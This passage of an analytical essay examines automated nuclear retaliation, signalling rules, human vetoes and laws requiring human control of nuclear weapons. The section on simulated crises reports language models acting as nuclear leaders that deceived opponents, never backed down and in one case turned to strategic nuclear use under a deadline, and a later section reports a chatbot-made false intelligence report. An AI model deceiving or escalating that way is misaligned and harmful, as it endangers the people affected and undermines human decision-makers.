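In the scenario, Russia was also making its nuclear threat to keep territory it had seized, much as Pakistan hoped in 1999 that its arsenal would make India accept Pakistani troops in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Sceptics of nuclear coercion regard Pakistan's attempt as a failure and doubt that such threats can work. Automation might therefore have done more to make the threat believable here than in Wu's case, retaliation for a grave attack, where many people would already believe a human leader. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might also help to deter attacks in the longer term or protect a state that fears decapitation, but they did not test either.

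Their results suggest a danger in Wu's proposal. If an automatic rule makes retaliation for an attack on the capital more believable, the same technology might also make a threat to protect stolen territory more believable. A state could build the system for the first purpose, then change its trigger to serve the second.

### Committing to a signal instead of to force

An automated launch system commits a state to use force. Sawada and colleagues propose that a state commit itself only to how it will signal its resolve. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as an island. The defender may turn out to value the island enough to fight for it (call this a resolved defender) or not (an unresolved one), and the challenger cannot see which. The game then proceeds in five steps:

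1. The defender publicly adopts a rule that assigns a visible action to each level of resolve. At this point it does not yet know how much it will value the island.
2. The defender learns how much the island is worth to it. The challenger privately learns what the island is worth to itself.
3. The defender takes the action that the rule requires.
4. The challenger sees the action and decides whether to attack.
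5. If the challenger attacks, the defender chooses freely between fighting and giving way.

The defender gets the full value of the island if nobody attacks and nothing if it gives way. If it fights, it gets the island's value multiplied by its chance of winning, minus its cost of war. In every case, it also loses what it spent on the signal. The challenger gets the island's value to itself if the defender gives way. If the defender fights, the challenger gets that value multiplied by its own chance of winning, minus its own cost of war.

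The ignorance assumed in the first step is plausible for a law passed years before a crisis, when nobody knows who will be in office or how much voters will care about the island. It is less plausible for a rule that a government adopts after a crisis has begun.

### Why a cheap signal is enough

This example uses a set of numbers from Sawada and colleagues, multiplied by ten, except that the defender can spend any amount from 1 upwards. The island is worth 30 to a resolved defender and 8 to an unresolved one. The defender has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. A war costs the defender 15 and the challenger 4.

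A resolved defender expects 0.6 × 30 − 15 = 3 from fighting, so it fights if attacked. An unresolved one expects 0.6 × 8 − 15 = −10.2, so it gives way. The island's value to the challenger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15. Against a defender that is sure to fight, the challenger gains from attacking only if 40 per cent of that value exceeds 4, so it attacks only if it values the island above 10. A defender known to be resolved therefore deters the challenger two-thirds of the time, while a defender known to be unresolved never does. At the start, the challenger thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defender is resolved.

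Without a prior rule, the resolved defender has to spend enough on a signal that an unresolved one would not copy it. A successful copy would save the island two-thirds of the time, which is worth 2/3 × 8 = 5.33 to the unresolved defender, so the signal must cost 5.33. After that cost, the resolved defender expects (2/3 × 30) + (1/3 × 3) − 5.33 = 15.67. The unresolved defender spends nothing and loses the island. Averaged over both possibilities, the defender expects 4.7.

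Now suppose the defender has committed in advance to spend 1 if it is resolved and nothing if it is not. The unresolved defender would still like to copy the signal, but this commitment prevents it, so the signal only has to be noticeable. The resolved defender now expects 20, and the average rises to 6.0.

The rule's only benefit is this saving. With or without it, war happens only if a resolved defender meets a challenger that values the island above 10, and the probability of that is 30 per cent of a third, or 10 per cent. The rule deters only challengers that the more expensive signal would also have deterred. It does not help the unresolved defender, which has to reveal that it will not fight and then loses the island.

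### How the signal can reverse its meaning

If the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, it can save even more by spending only when it is unresolved. Suppose the chance of resolve is 70 per cent. Under the ordinary rule, the defender spends 1 when it is resolved, which is seven cases in ten, and its expected payoff is 14.0. If the rule instead requires it to spend 1 only when it is unresolved, it spends in three cases in ten and its expected payoff is 14.4. An attacker who knows the rule would then take inaction as a sign of resolve and an expensive naval exercise as a sign that the defender will give way.

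Schools use the same logic when they ask parents to phone only if a child is ill. Most children attend on most days, so this takes fewer calls than asking parents to confirm attendance.

But states would find it hard to persuade an enemy to interpret military measures in reverse. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the Russians would notice immediately if the United States lowered its alert level and would treat this as a sign, though he did not expect them to see it as a sign of strength. Under a reversed rule, an adversary that had not heard of the rule, or did not trust it, would attack just when the defender was ready to fight.

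In practice, a measure such as mobilising troops not only costs money but also improves the odds of winning, as in Slantchev's model. A reversed rule would therefore make the defender strengthen its forces when it did not intend to use them and leave them unchanged when it did. Sawada and colleagues set this effect aside to study the information that a signal carries. The reversed rule thus makes most sense for measures that use up resources without strengthening the force.

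### Penalties for retreat

The model also covers tying hands, in which the defender risks a penalty for retreating. The table compares the methods in the island example, assuming a 30 per cent chance of resolve.

| How the defender shows resolve | Defender's average payoff | Chance of attack | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 2.2 | 90% | 27% |
| Spending, without a prior rule | 4.7 | 80% | 10% |
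| Spending, under a prior rule | 6.0 | 80% | 10% |
| A penalty for retreat of at most 6 | 4.4 | 84% | 17% |
| A penalty for retreat above 10.2 | 7.7 | 33% | 33% |

A penalty above 10.2 for retreating gives the defender the best payoff. An unresolved defender would lose 10.2 by fighting, so under a larger penalty it fights too. It accepts the penalty because the challenger now stays away two-thirds of the time, which raises the unresolved defender's average payoff from zero to about 1.9. Attacks fall from 80 to 33 per cent, but every attack now leads to war, so war becomes more than three times as likely as under the spending rule.

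A large penalty does not always have this effect. If the island's value to the challenger could be anything up to 25, a defender that was sure to fight would deter the challenger only 40 per cent of the time. An unresolved defender would then rather lose the island than commit itself to fighting. A resolved defender could show its resolve by accepting a penalty of 5.33, which it would never incur, and war would be no more likely than under the spending rule.

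A penalty that is too small causes wars through bluffing. With a limit of 6, the unresolved defender accepts the penalty about one time in ten and hopes that nobody attacks. The challenger knows this and trusts the signal less, so it sometimes attacks a resolved defender that it would have left alone if it had known it was resolved.

Raising a small penalty can make the defender worse off. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the defender is resolved, both resolved and unresolved defenders accept any penalty up to about 3.8, so accepting one does not show which kind a defender is. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 therefore only increases the unresolved defender's loss when its bluff fails, and the defender's average payoff falls from about 8.8 to 8.3.

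The ranking therefore depends on how large a penalty a government can create, and there is little evidence of very large penalties. An automatic launch system, which removes the option of retreat, would belong in the bottom row of the table, which has the best payoff for the defender and the greatest chance of war.

The comparison is less useful for nuclear war. The spending rule works by revealing which defenders would rather fight than give way. If nuclear war would be so destructive that no defender would prefer it, there is no difference to reveal, and Sawada and colleagues say spending then has no value as a signal. A signalling rule could still help in a dispute over an island or a border, where some governments would fight and others would not, but it cannot solve the problem Schwartz and Horowitz address, in which carrying out the threat would be irrational for everyone.

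The model also leaves out fear as a reason to attack. Its challenger attacks only because it wants the island, never because it thinks the defender is about to attack. In a crisis like those in Johnson's Taiwan scenarios, a visible military measure could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

### Writing the rule into law or software

Sawada and colleagues suggest that a state could commit itself to a signalling rule by law. They point to American practices that contain parts of the idea, such as the DEFCON alert scale. McNamara's remarks in 1962 showed that an alert could be visible and costly. He also complained that the bombers were using up many spare parts. A federal regulation on Graduated Mobilization Response, a system for preparing the economy for war in stages, treats those preparations as a way to make conflict less likely. The National Security Strategy of 1990 called for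 graduated responses that would signal American resolve.

These plans mostly tie actions to the level of danger, while the model requires a rule that ties them to how much the government cares. A law would need some way to measure that. With a public measure, such as a two-thirds vote in parliament to defend the island, the enemy can see the result for itself and learns little more from the ships. But if the measure is secret, such as the president's private judgement, the enemy cannot check whether the government applied the rule honestly.

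An unresolved government would have a strong motive to cheat. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of resolve, it gets nothing if it obeys the rule. By falsely claiming to be resolved and spending 1, it would gain 4.33 on average if the challenger trusted the signal. Cheating is even easier under the reversed rule, because the government only has to skip an expensive exercise and say the weather prevented it.

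Sawada and colleagues rely on executive agencies to carry out the law, in a country where the rule of law is strong. That might work if the officials who order the signal, such as a committee of senior legislators with access to secret advice, do not answer to the president on that matter. But the committee would have to judge whether the president would really fight, and it might prefer to help him bluff.

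Their other suggestion is an automated system that assesses resolve, chooses the matching action and carries it out. It might issue warnings that set off costly measures, or use up ammunition and equipment without hurting anyone. An error would normally do far less harm than a mistaken launch, though an enemy could interpret unexpected firing as an attack. The software would still depend on whoever supplies its information. It could count ships and read parliamentary votes, but it could not observe what a president would be willing to sacrifice, and a president who wanted to bluff could give it false answers.

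Sawada and colleagues cite Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that people see automated systems as commitments. But Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment tested a machine that would use force, not one that would honestly report whether its owner was willing to use force.

### How a small doubt weakens a cheap signal

Sawada and colleagues leave to future research the case in which a government can override its own rule, but the example gives a rough idea of what would happen. Suppose an unresolved government manages to override the rule and send the false signal one time in five. A challenger that sees the signal then puts the chance that the government is resolved at 68 per cent instead of 100. The signal deters the challenger 31 per cent of the time instead of 67, and the defender's average payoff drops from 6.0 to 3.3.

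That is worse than the 4.7 the defender could expect without any rule. In this example, a cheap signal loses its advantage once the chance of an override exceeds about 6 per cent. The expensive signal does not have this weakness, because a government that lacked resolve would not want to copy it even if it could. A prior rule therefore saves money but relies on the adversary trusting the rule instead of the expense, and only a government with very reliable institutions can expect that trust.

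The adversary must also notice the signal. Sawada and colleagues mention that opponents may misinterpret actions that are too similar. Sending one more patrol boat is cheap, but the adversary's analysts may not notice it among the usual traffic. The defender therefore needs a signal that the adversary can reliably tell apart from ordinary activity, and even the cheapest such signal may cost much more than the defender would like.

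Experience could build some trust, but slowly, because a challenger learns whether a signal was honest only by attacking and seeing whether the defender fights. If the signal deters the attack, nobody outside the government learns whether it was a bluff.

### Proving that a launch system is switched on

A state with an automated launch system faces a harder version of the same problem. In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the state is unlikely to show an enemy the system's source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. If such a system helps a state get its way, states without one have a reason to claim they have it.

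Even with full access to the code, an enemy could verify only part of the claim. In *Using Rose and Compass for Authentication*, which concerns software for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, White (2009) defined authentication as establishing that a program performs only its intended purpose, and does so correctly and reliably over many years. An enemy would want to know that a launch system fires after the trigger and never fires otherwise.

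The Nautilus Institute, a nuclear security research organisation, describes how specialists split this kind of proof into two steps for the networks that carry nuclear orders. They first prove that a protocol, the rules for exchanging messages, has the properties they want, and then that a particular program follows it. Both proofs could succeed even if the computer in the bunker were running a different program.

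Arms control inspectors have a similar difficulty with the instruments they use to check warheads. They can compare a program's digital fingerprint with that of an approved copy, or analyse its code without running it. But *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that these methods may miss changes to outside software libraries or to the hardware. It proposes testing the whole instrument with random challenges, so that a change anywhere in it might show up in the responses.

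Such a test assumes that the owner lets inspectors in and that a wrong answer does no harm. To test a launch system, inspectors would have to feed it false signs of an attack. This could start a war if the system were connected to the weapons, and disconnecting it first would prevent the test from showing what it does when connected. Inspectors also could not rule out a hidden way to stop the system, such as a private instruction to missile crews to ignore the computer.

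A state would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz mention demonstrations, public announcements and private messages to the target. A demonstration would show that the equipment works, but not that it is switched on. The Soviet test of 1984, for instance, did not reveal whether Perimeter could act without a human order. A public announcement puts a leader's reputation at risk only if somebody can later show that it was false.

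The enemy can also consider what kind of government is making the claim. In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that people may more readily believe a ruler who distrusts his own army, or one who is losing a war and has little left to lose. A signalling law needs nearly the opposite conditions to be believable, because it depends on officials who would obey it against the leader's wishes. The two kinds of commitment may therefore suit different states.

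An announcement alone might not persuade many people. Suppose an enemy initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has automated its launch system. Suppose also that a state that had done so would announce it nine times in ten, while a state that had not would falsely announce it three times in ten. After hearing the announcement, the enemy should raise its estimate from 10 to 25 per cent. If the effect in the first survey shrank in proportion to that estimate, the 12.3-point gain in credibility would become about 3 points.

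Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a reasonable chance that the system exists might make an enemy more willing to back down. This is plausible because the possible loss is so large, and a state might prefer to leave its enemy uncertain. But their surveys cannot show how much doubt it would take to remove the effect, because everyone who read the automated version also read that intelligence had confirmed the system's existence.

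A leader making such a threat would do best with a machine that everyone else believes nobody can stop and a secret switch that stops it, because the threat would have the credibility of automation and the leader would keep control. An enemy can work this out too, so it has reason to suspect a hidden switch even after seeing the machine.

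## What a human check catches and what it misses

A switch that secretly stops an automatic launch would help only if the person holding it could tell a false alarm from a real attack. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a reported American missile attack was a false alarm. Many people cite him as proof that a human should make the final decision. Wu disagrees and regards last-minute human control as mostly symbolic. The evidence suggests that a human check can prevent a disaster, but only under conditions that are hard to preserve in a crisis.

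### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow that received data from the new Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the system reported a missile launch from an American base, and then four more within minutes. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported it as a false alarm. In later interviews he said he expected a first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and the operators who checked the satellite images by eye could not see a missile. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain, and put the odds at fifty-fifty. Investigators later concluded that the satellites' sensors had mistaken sunlight reflecting off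 high clouds for missile exhaust.

Petrov could not launch anything, and a mistaken report from him would not have started a war by itself, because the decision belonged to the country's leaders. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for The Washington Post in 1999, reported that the alarm had already reached the General Staff automatically because the launches seemed to be coming so quickly. Petrov's report therefore gave his superiors a reason to disbelieve a warning they already had. If he had confirmed it, the leaders would have had both the automatic alarm and the responsible officer's confirmation, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

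If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, Soviet leaders would still have had another check. According to General Korobushin, radar could confirm an attack about sixteen minutes after the satellites reported it, and the radars would have found nothing. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even have considered using nuclear weapons on data from a single system, though the Russian government had an interest in seeming careful. Frightened leaders would probably have had a quarter of an hour to decide whether to wait for the radar.

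Petrov's success also depended partly on luck. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that another officer on that shift would have reported an attack. His reasoning about the five missiles could also have failed, because an American planner who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks could have started a war by firing five missiles at the command centres around Moscow.

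A machine with a standing rule to launch on a satellite warning would have started a nuclear war that night, while one that waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, as Perimeter's sensors did, would not have launched. The false alarm is therefore strong evidence against the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, which would have to act on warning, but weaker evidence against the narrow triggers that Wu expects designers to choose.

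### Why Wu calls human insurance a fallacy

Wu argues that people in an existential crisis have too little time and information to reflect, so they mostly follow protocols and standing orders. An apparent judgement is therefore often a choice somebody made earlier. He thinks a human in the loop is useful mainly for political reasons, because it lets a state say that a person made the decision and gives everyone somebody to blame.

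He calls the belief that human involvement insures against errors a fallacy, because people have never corrected errors reliably. He says Cold War governments built automatic or semi-automatic systems because they did not trust human intervention under pressure.

Petrov's case contradicts the first argument and partly supports the second. He rejected a warning that the machine had rated as highly reliable, so he was not simply carrying out an earlier choice. But if another officer would have passed the warning on, the protection was as uneven as Wu says. The Cold War record is less clear than Wu suggests, since by some accounts Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic trigger.

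An unreliable safeguard can still be worth having. People keep smoke alarms that sometimes fail, because the alarms are cheap and a fire can do great damage. Wu therefore has to show that the drawbacks of the human check outweigh its benefits, and he does not try to measure either.

### An illustrative sum of yearly risks

The table compares three arrangements. Every input is invented, so the calculation only shows which inputs matter most and does not estimate the risk of any real war.

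| Arrangement | Deliberate attack, per year | False activation, per year | Total per year | Total over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders decide in the crisis | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 21% |
| A standing rule without a veto | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 38% |
| A standing rule with a veto | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 13% |

The standing rule deters some attacks, so the chance of a deliberate attack falls from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent a year. But a false alarm meets the rule's trigger in one year out of a hundred, and without a human veto the response goes ahead. A person with a veto stops the response to nine in ten of those false alarms. The enemy may hope that this person will also stop a justified response, which raises the chance of a deliberate attack to 0.25 per cent a year.

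Removing the veto would prevent deliberate attacks worth 0.05 percentage points of risk a year, but it would let through the nine-tenths of false alarms that the veto now stops. If f is the yearly chance that a false alarm meets the trigger, removing the veto pays only when

0.9f < 0.05%,

which means that f must be below about 0.056 per cent, or one false alarm in 1,800 years.

A strict enough trigger might meet this standard, as Wu can reply, but nobody could confirm that from experience. After eighty years without a false alarm, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that false alarms happen less than about once in 27 years. To support the figure of one in 1,800 years, they would need about 5,400 years without one. Engineers can test the parts and simulate attacks, but those tests cover only the failures that somebody has imagined, and the designers of the Soviet satellites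 had evidently not allowed for that pattern of sunlight on clouds.

The result also holds fairly well if the veto greatly weakens the threat. Suppose the enemy counts on the veto so heavily that the rule deters no more attacks than leaders would, and the chance of a deliberate attack returns to 0.5 per cent. Removing the veto would then be worthwhile if false alarms were rarer than one in 300 years, which is still a demanding standard.

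The human veto also does not have to be very reliable to be better than no veto. With false alarms at 1 per cent a year, it is worth keeping if it stops more than one in twenty of them. But it has to be much more reliable to justify adopting a standing rule in the first place. Unless people stop at least 65 per cent of the machine's false alarms, the total risk is higher than if leaders decide in the crisis.

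The calculation treats an accidental war as no worse than a deliberate attack. It also uses the same yearly figures for calm periods and crises, although in a crisis both kinds of risk would rise and the person with the veto would be under the most pressure.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

A person checking a machine can fail by trusting it too much or too little. Automation bias can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The opposite is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

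In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested both in a survey comparing 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many American army officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Respondents first tried to identify a target in an imagined military task. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Someone who gives up a right answer because the algorithm suggests a wrong one shows automation bias.

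The West Point cadets were less prone to these distortions than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated to the quality of its advice. The researchers had reasons to expect either this result or the opposite. Officers might trust algorithms too readily because they need to act fast, know their own limits and lack technical knowledge of AI. But cadets are taught about AI and military decisions, and they know that they may one day use such systems in combat, which might make them more careful.

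This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The public took the survey earlier, so the cadets may have had more time to get used to AI. The public sample also came from nine countries, not just the United States, and national attitudes to AI may differ. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a small bonus in a course they were taking, and the most careful students may have been the most likely to respond. Identifying a target on a questionnaire is also far easier than deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun.

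Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is worrying for a veto on retaliation, because an officer might see a well-designed launch system give correct answers every day for twenty years. Improving the system would make false alarms rarer, but it could also make the officer less likely to catch one.

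Chatbots may make the problem worse. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The research was not military, but an intelligence analyst with a long queue of reports has a similar temptation to accept a fluent answer.

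Distrusting a machine can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own mistaken judgement. Officers who are trained to overrule machines must also learn when the machine is likely to be right.

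### AI advisers in simulated nuclear crises

The person with the veto may also ask an AI system what to do, and its advice could depend on its estimate of the time left. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

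On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and then forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers to rank them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that the escalation was a mistake.

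The models used deception and reasoned at length about each other's beliefs. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict escalated faster when both sides had high credibility. If human leaders behaved the same way, a rule that made threats more believable could make some crises worse.

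Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

An officer might learn to trust an AI adviser in long, calm exercises and then receive very different advice in a real crisis with ten minutes left. If the officer also tends to accept its advice, the human check adds little. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found a similar sensitivity to how a scenario is worded. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the language models they tested were also significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

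GPT-5.2's record against other models, however, comes from just four open-ended games and eight with a deadline, so a couple of different outcomes would change the percentages a great deal. The two sets of games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference in results. The models acted as leaders instead of advising a person who could reject their proposals, and no humans played the same games for comparison. A model may also have treated the crisis as a game to win, since nothing real was at stake. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

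The simulation supports the need to test AI advisers under realistic deadlines more strongly than it supports the claim that AI would start a nuclear war. One simple test would be to give a model the same evidence several times and change only the time limit. If its estimate of whether an attack was real also changed, the deadline would be partly influencing its advice.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

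In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to produce the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

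Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest, which had come from the American special operations command for the Pacific. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. It was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

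Military aircraft were already in the air when officials realised that the report was false, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The article does not name the officials or explain how they found the mistake. It is therefore unclear whether they followed a required procedure, which would probably work again, or whether somebody happened to have doubts, which might not happen next time.

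Before that, the human checks had failed repeatedly. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and the operation's planners accepted the report. The report's standard format may have made the planners more likely to accept it, because the false claim looked like any other finished intelligence. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, a reader might have asked to see the manifest. Hindustan Times also reports that, according to intelligence experts, American agencies have no single standard for verifying these tools' output.

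One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". That may exaggerate the danger, because an earlier false accusation about a Chinese ship made China furious, but neither side used force. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that the Yinhe, a container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The United States pressed for an inspection, and after several weeks inspectors in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. The case also shows that analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI. A chatbot mainly lets one analyst produce a convincing report faster, which leaves others less time to question it.

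Human and machine error are harder to separate in a much deadlier case from the same war. On 28 February an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) uses the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. But the former officials and other sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven, the American military's AI targeting system.

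These accounts may be compatible. People may have failed to update the intelligence, and others may then have trusted it because it came through Maven. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in an American army corps used Maven to match the targeting performance of a unit that had needed more than two thousand in Iraq. A team that small can work much faster, but it has far fewer people who might notice that a target is now a school.

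### What makes a check real

A person with a veto needs enough time to learn something new before the response becomes irreversible. In 1983, radar would have taken sixteen minutes to confirm or contradict the satellite warning. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute, too little for the computer to reclassify the aircraft. A drafter should therefore compare the veto period with the time the next independent evidence takes to arrive. If radar takes sixteen minutes and the veto expires after five, the officer has to decide without the radar evidence.

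Waiting is easier if the first steps of a response are reversible. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, is reversible, creates commitments or narrows later options. Calling officers to their posts can be discreet and easy to undo. Sending aircraft towards a Chinese ship is visible, and China might have responded before the Americans found their mistake.

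The officer also needs information that did not come through the machine. Suppose half of all false alarms come from faults that also corrupt what the officer sees, for example because a single program processes all the sensor data. If he stops only 10 per cent of those false alarms and 90 per cent of the rest, he stops half overall. In the earlier calculation, the yearly risk under a rule with a veto would then rise from 0.35 to 0.75 per cent, which is higher than the 0.6 per cent when leaders decide.

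AI can help here if engineers keep it separate from the system that raises the alarm. Agahi describes software that could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check sensor readings for signs of a faulty instrument. Such a program might have helped Petrov. But the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is looking at ways to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. This may reveal links that analysts would miss, but an officer who sees only the combined result may not know when it depends on a single sensor.

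Training can reduce automation bias, though the West Point survey does not establish by how much. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that exercises should include wrong answers that the machine presents with confidence, so that officers do not see it succeed every time. Too many planted errors might teach officers to ignore the machine, as the Vincennes crew did. Exercises should also penalise both acting on a false alarm and stopping a justified response, because an officer who practises only the stopping of false alarms may stop justified responses too.

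The person doing the check must be able to refuse without ruining his career or needing someone else's permission. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but by his account they later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. An officer who expects punishment for a mistaken veto, but not for letting a false alarm through, has a strong reason not to veto.

Whether a human check works can also depend on the rank of the person objecting. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain had ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov helped to calm him. Others have disputed how close the captain came to firing. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine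 brigade, so the captain could not easily ignore him. A junior officer would have found it much harder to object.

As Wu says, real authority to refuse gives an enemy somebody to frighten or persuade. A government could reduce this danger by giving the veto to officers whose names and location are secret, and by letting them refuse only if the trigger has not been met. The enemy could not easily threaten such officers, and they would have no power to bargain. But they also could not call off the response to a real attack that was a mistake, even if the other side's president was on the telephone explaining it.

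## Laws and agreements that require a human decision

A government can give officers a veto this year and remove it next year without telling anyone. Several governments have promised not to do this with nuclear weapons. These promises are the opposite of Wu's pre-commitments because they keep control rather than give it up, as Schelling's driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. Most of them cover the decision to launch but leave much of what happens before it unregulated.

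### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made one of the widest promises in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use.

The word "executing" matters because a government could use Wu's distinction between deciding and executing to reconcile a dead hand with a promise about "decisions" alone, but not with the 2022 wording.

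The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice a president would rely on. But the three governments did not say which actions are "critical", and "involvement" may amount to very little. For example, the analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 was involved throughout. The paper is not legally binding and provides for no inspections, and Russia and China did not join it.

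The American Congress put part of the principle into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists include checks that an order is genuine and "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The checks are a useful addition to the requirement for human action, because a convincing fake order could lead a crew to launch by hand.

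Section 1638 is only a statement of policy, however. It sets no penalty for a breach and withholds no funding. Members of Congress could question officials about a breach, but only if they had reason to suspect one in a highly secret programme. The section also concerns only AI, so its wording would not cover a launch program made of simple if/then rules, although such a program would break the 2022 promise.

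The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in 2023, would have gone further by barring federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system not under "meaningful human control". A spending ban is easier to enforce than a statement of policy, because auditors can ask what the money paid for. Congress did not pass the 2023 bill. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills to preserve human judgement, accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had become law by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

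In December 2025, the UN General Assembly called for exclusively human control over nuclear command systems and rejected letting AI start a strike on its own, in resolution 80/23, according to Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site. The resolution does not bind states, and the Assembly has no way to check whether they comply.

Pravda.Ru also reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that they objected to vague language that could restrict military development. Its brief report gives a single reason for all nine governments, though their reasons may well have differed. The United States, Britain and France had already accepted human control in principle, so they more likely objected to the resolution's scope or wording than to the idea that people should decide on nuclear use.

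### From Lima to Shenzhen

China made its first such promise to the United States in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that an official Chinese summary repeated the point. The sentence does not mention AI, so it arguably covers any machine. But it applies only to the decision, and neither government explained how the other could check whether it was keeping the promise.

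Two years later, it seemed that Russia might join. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the United States, China and Russia were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* describes this as the main focus of several weeks of talks. Russia was cautious because formal restrictions could limit its military freedom of action. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Beijing opposed putting nuclear disarmament on the agenda.

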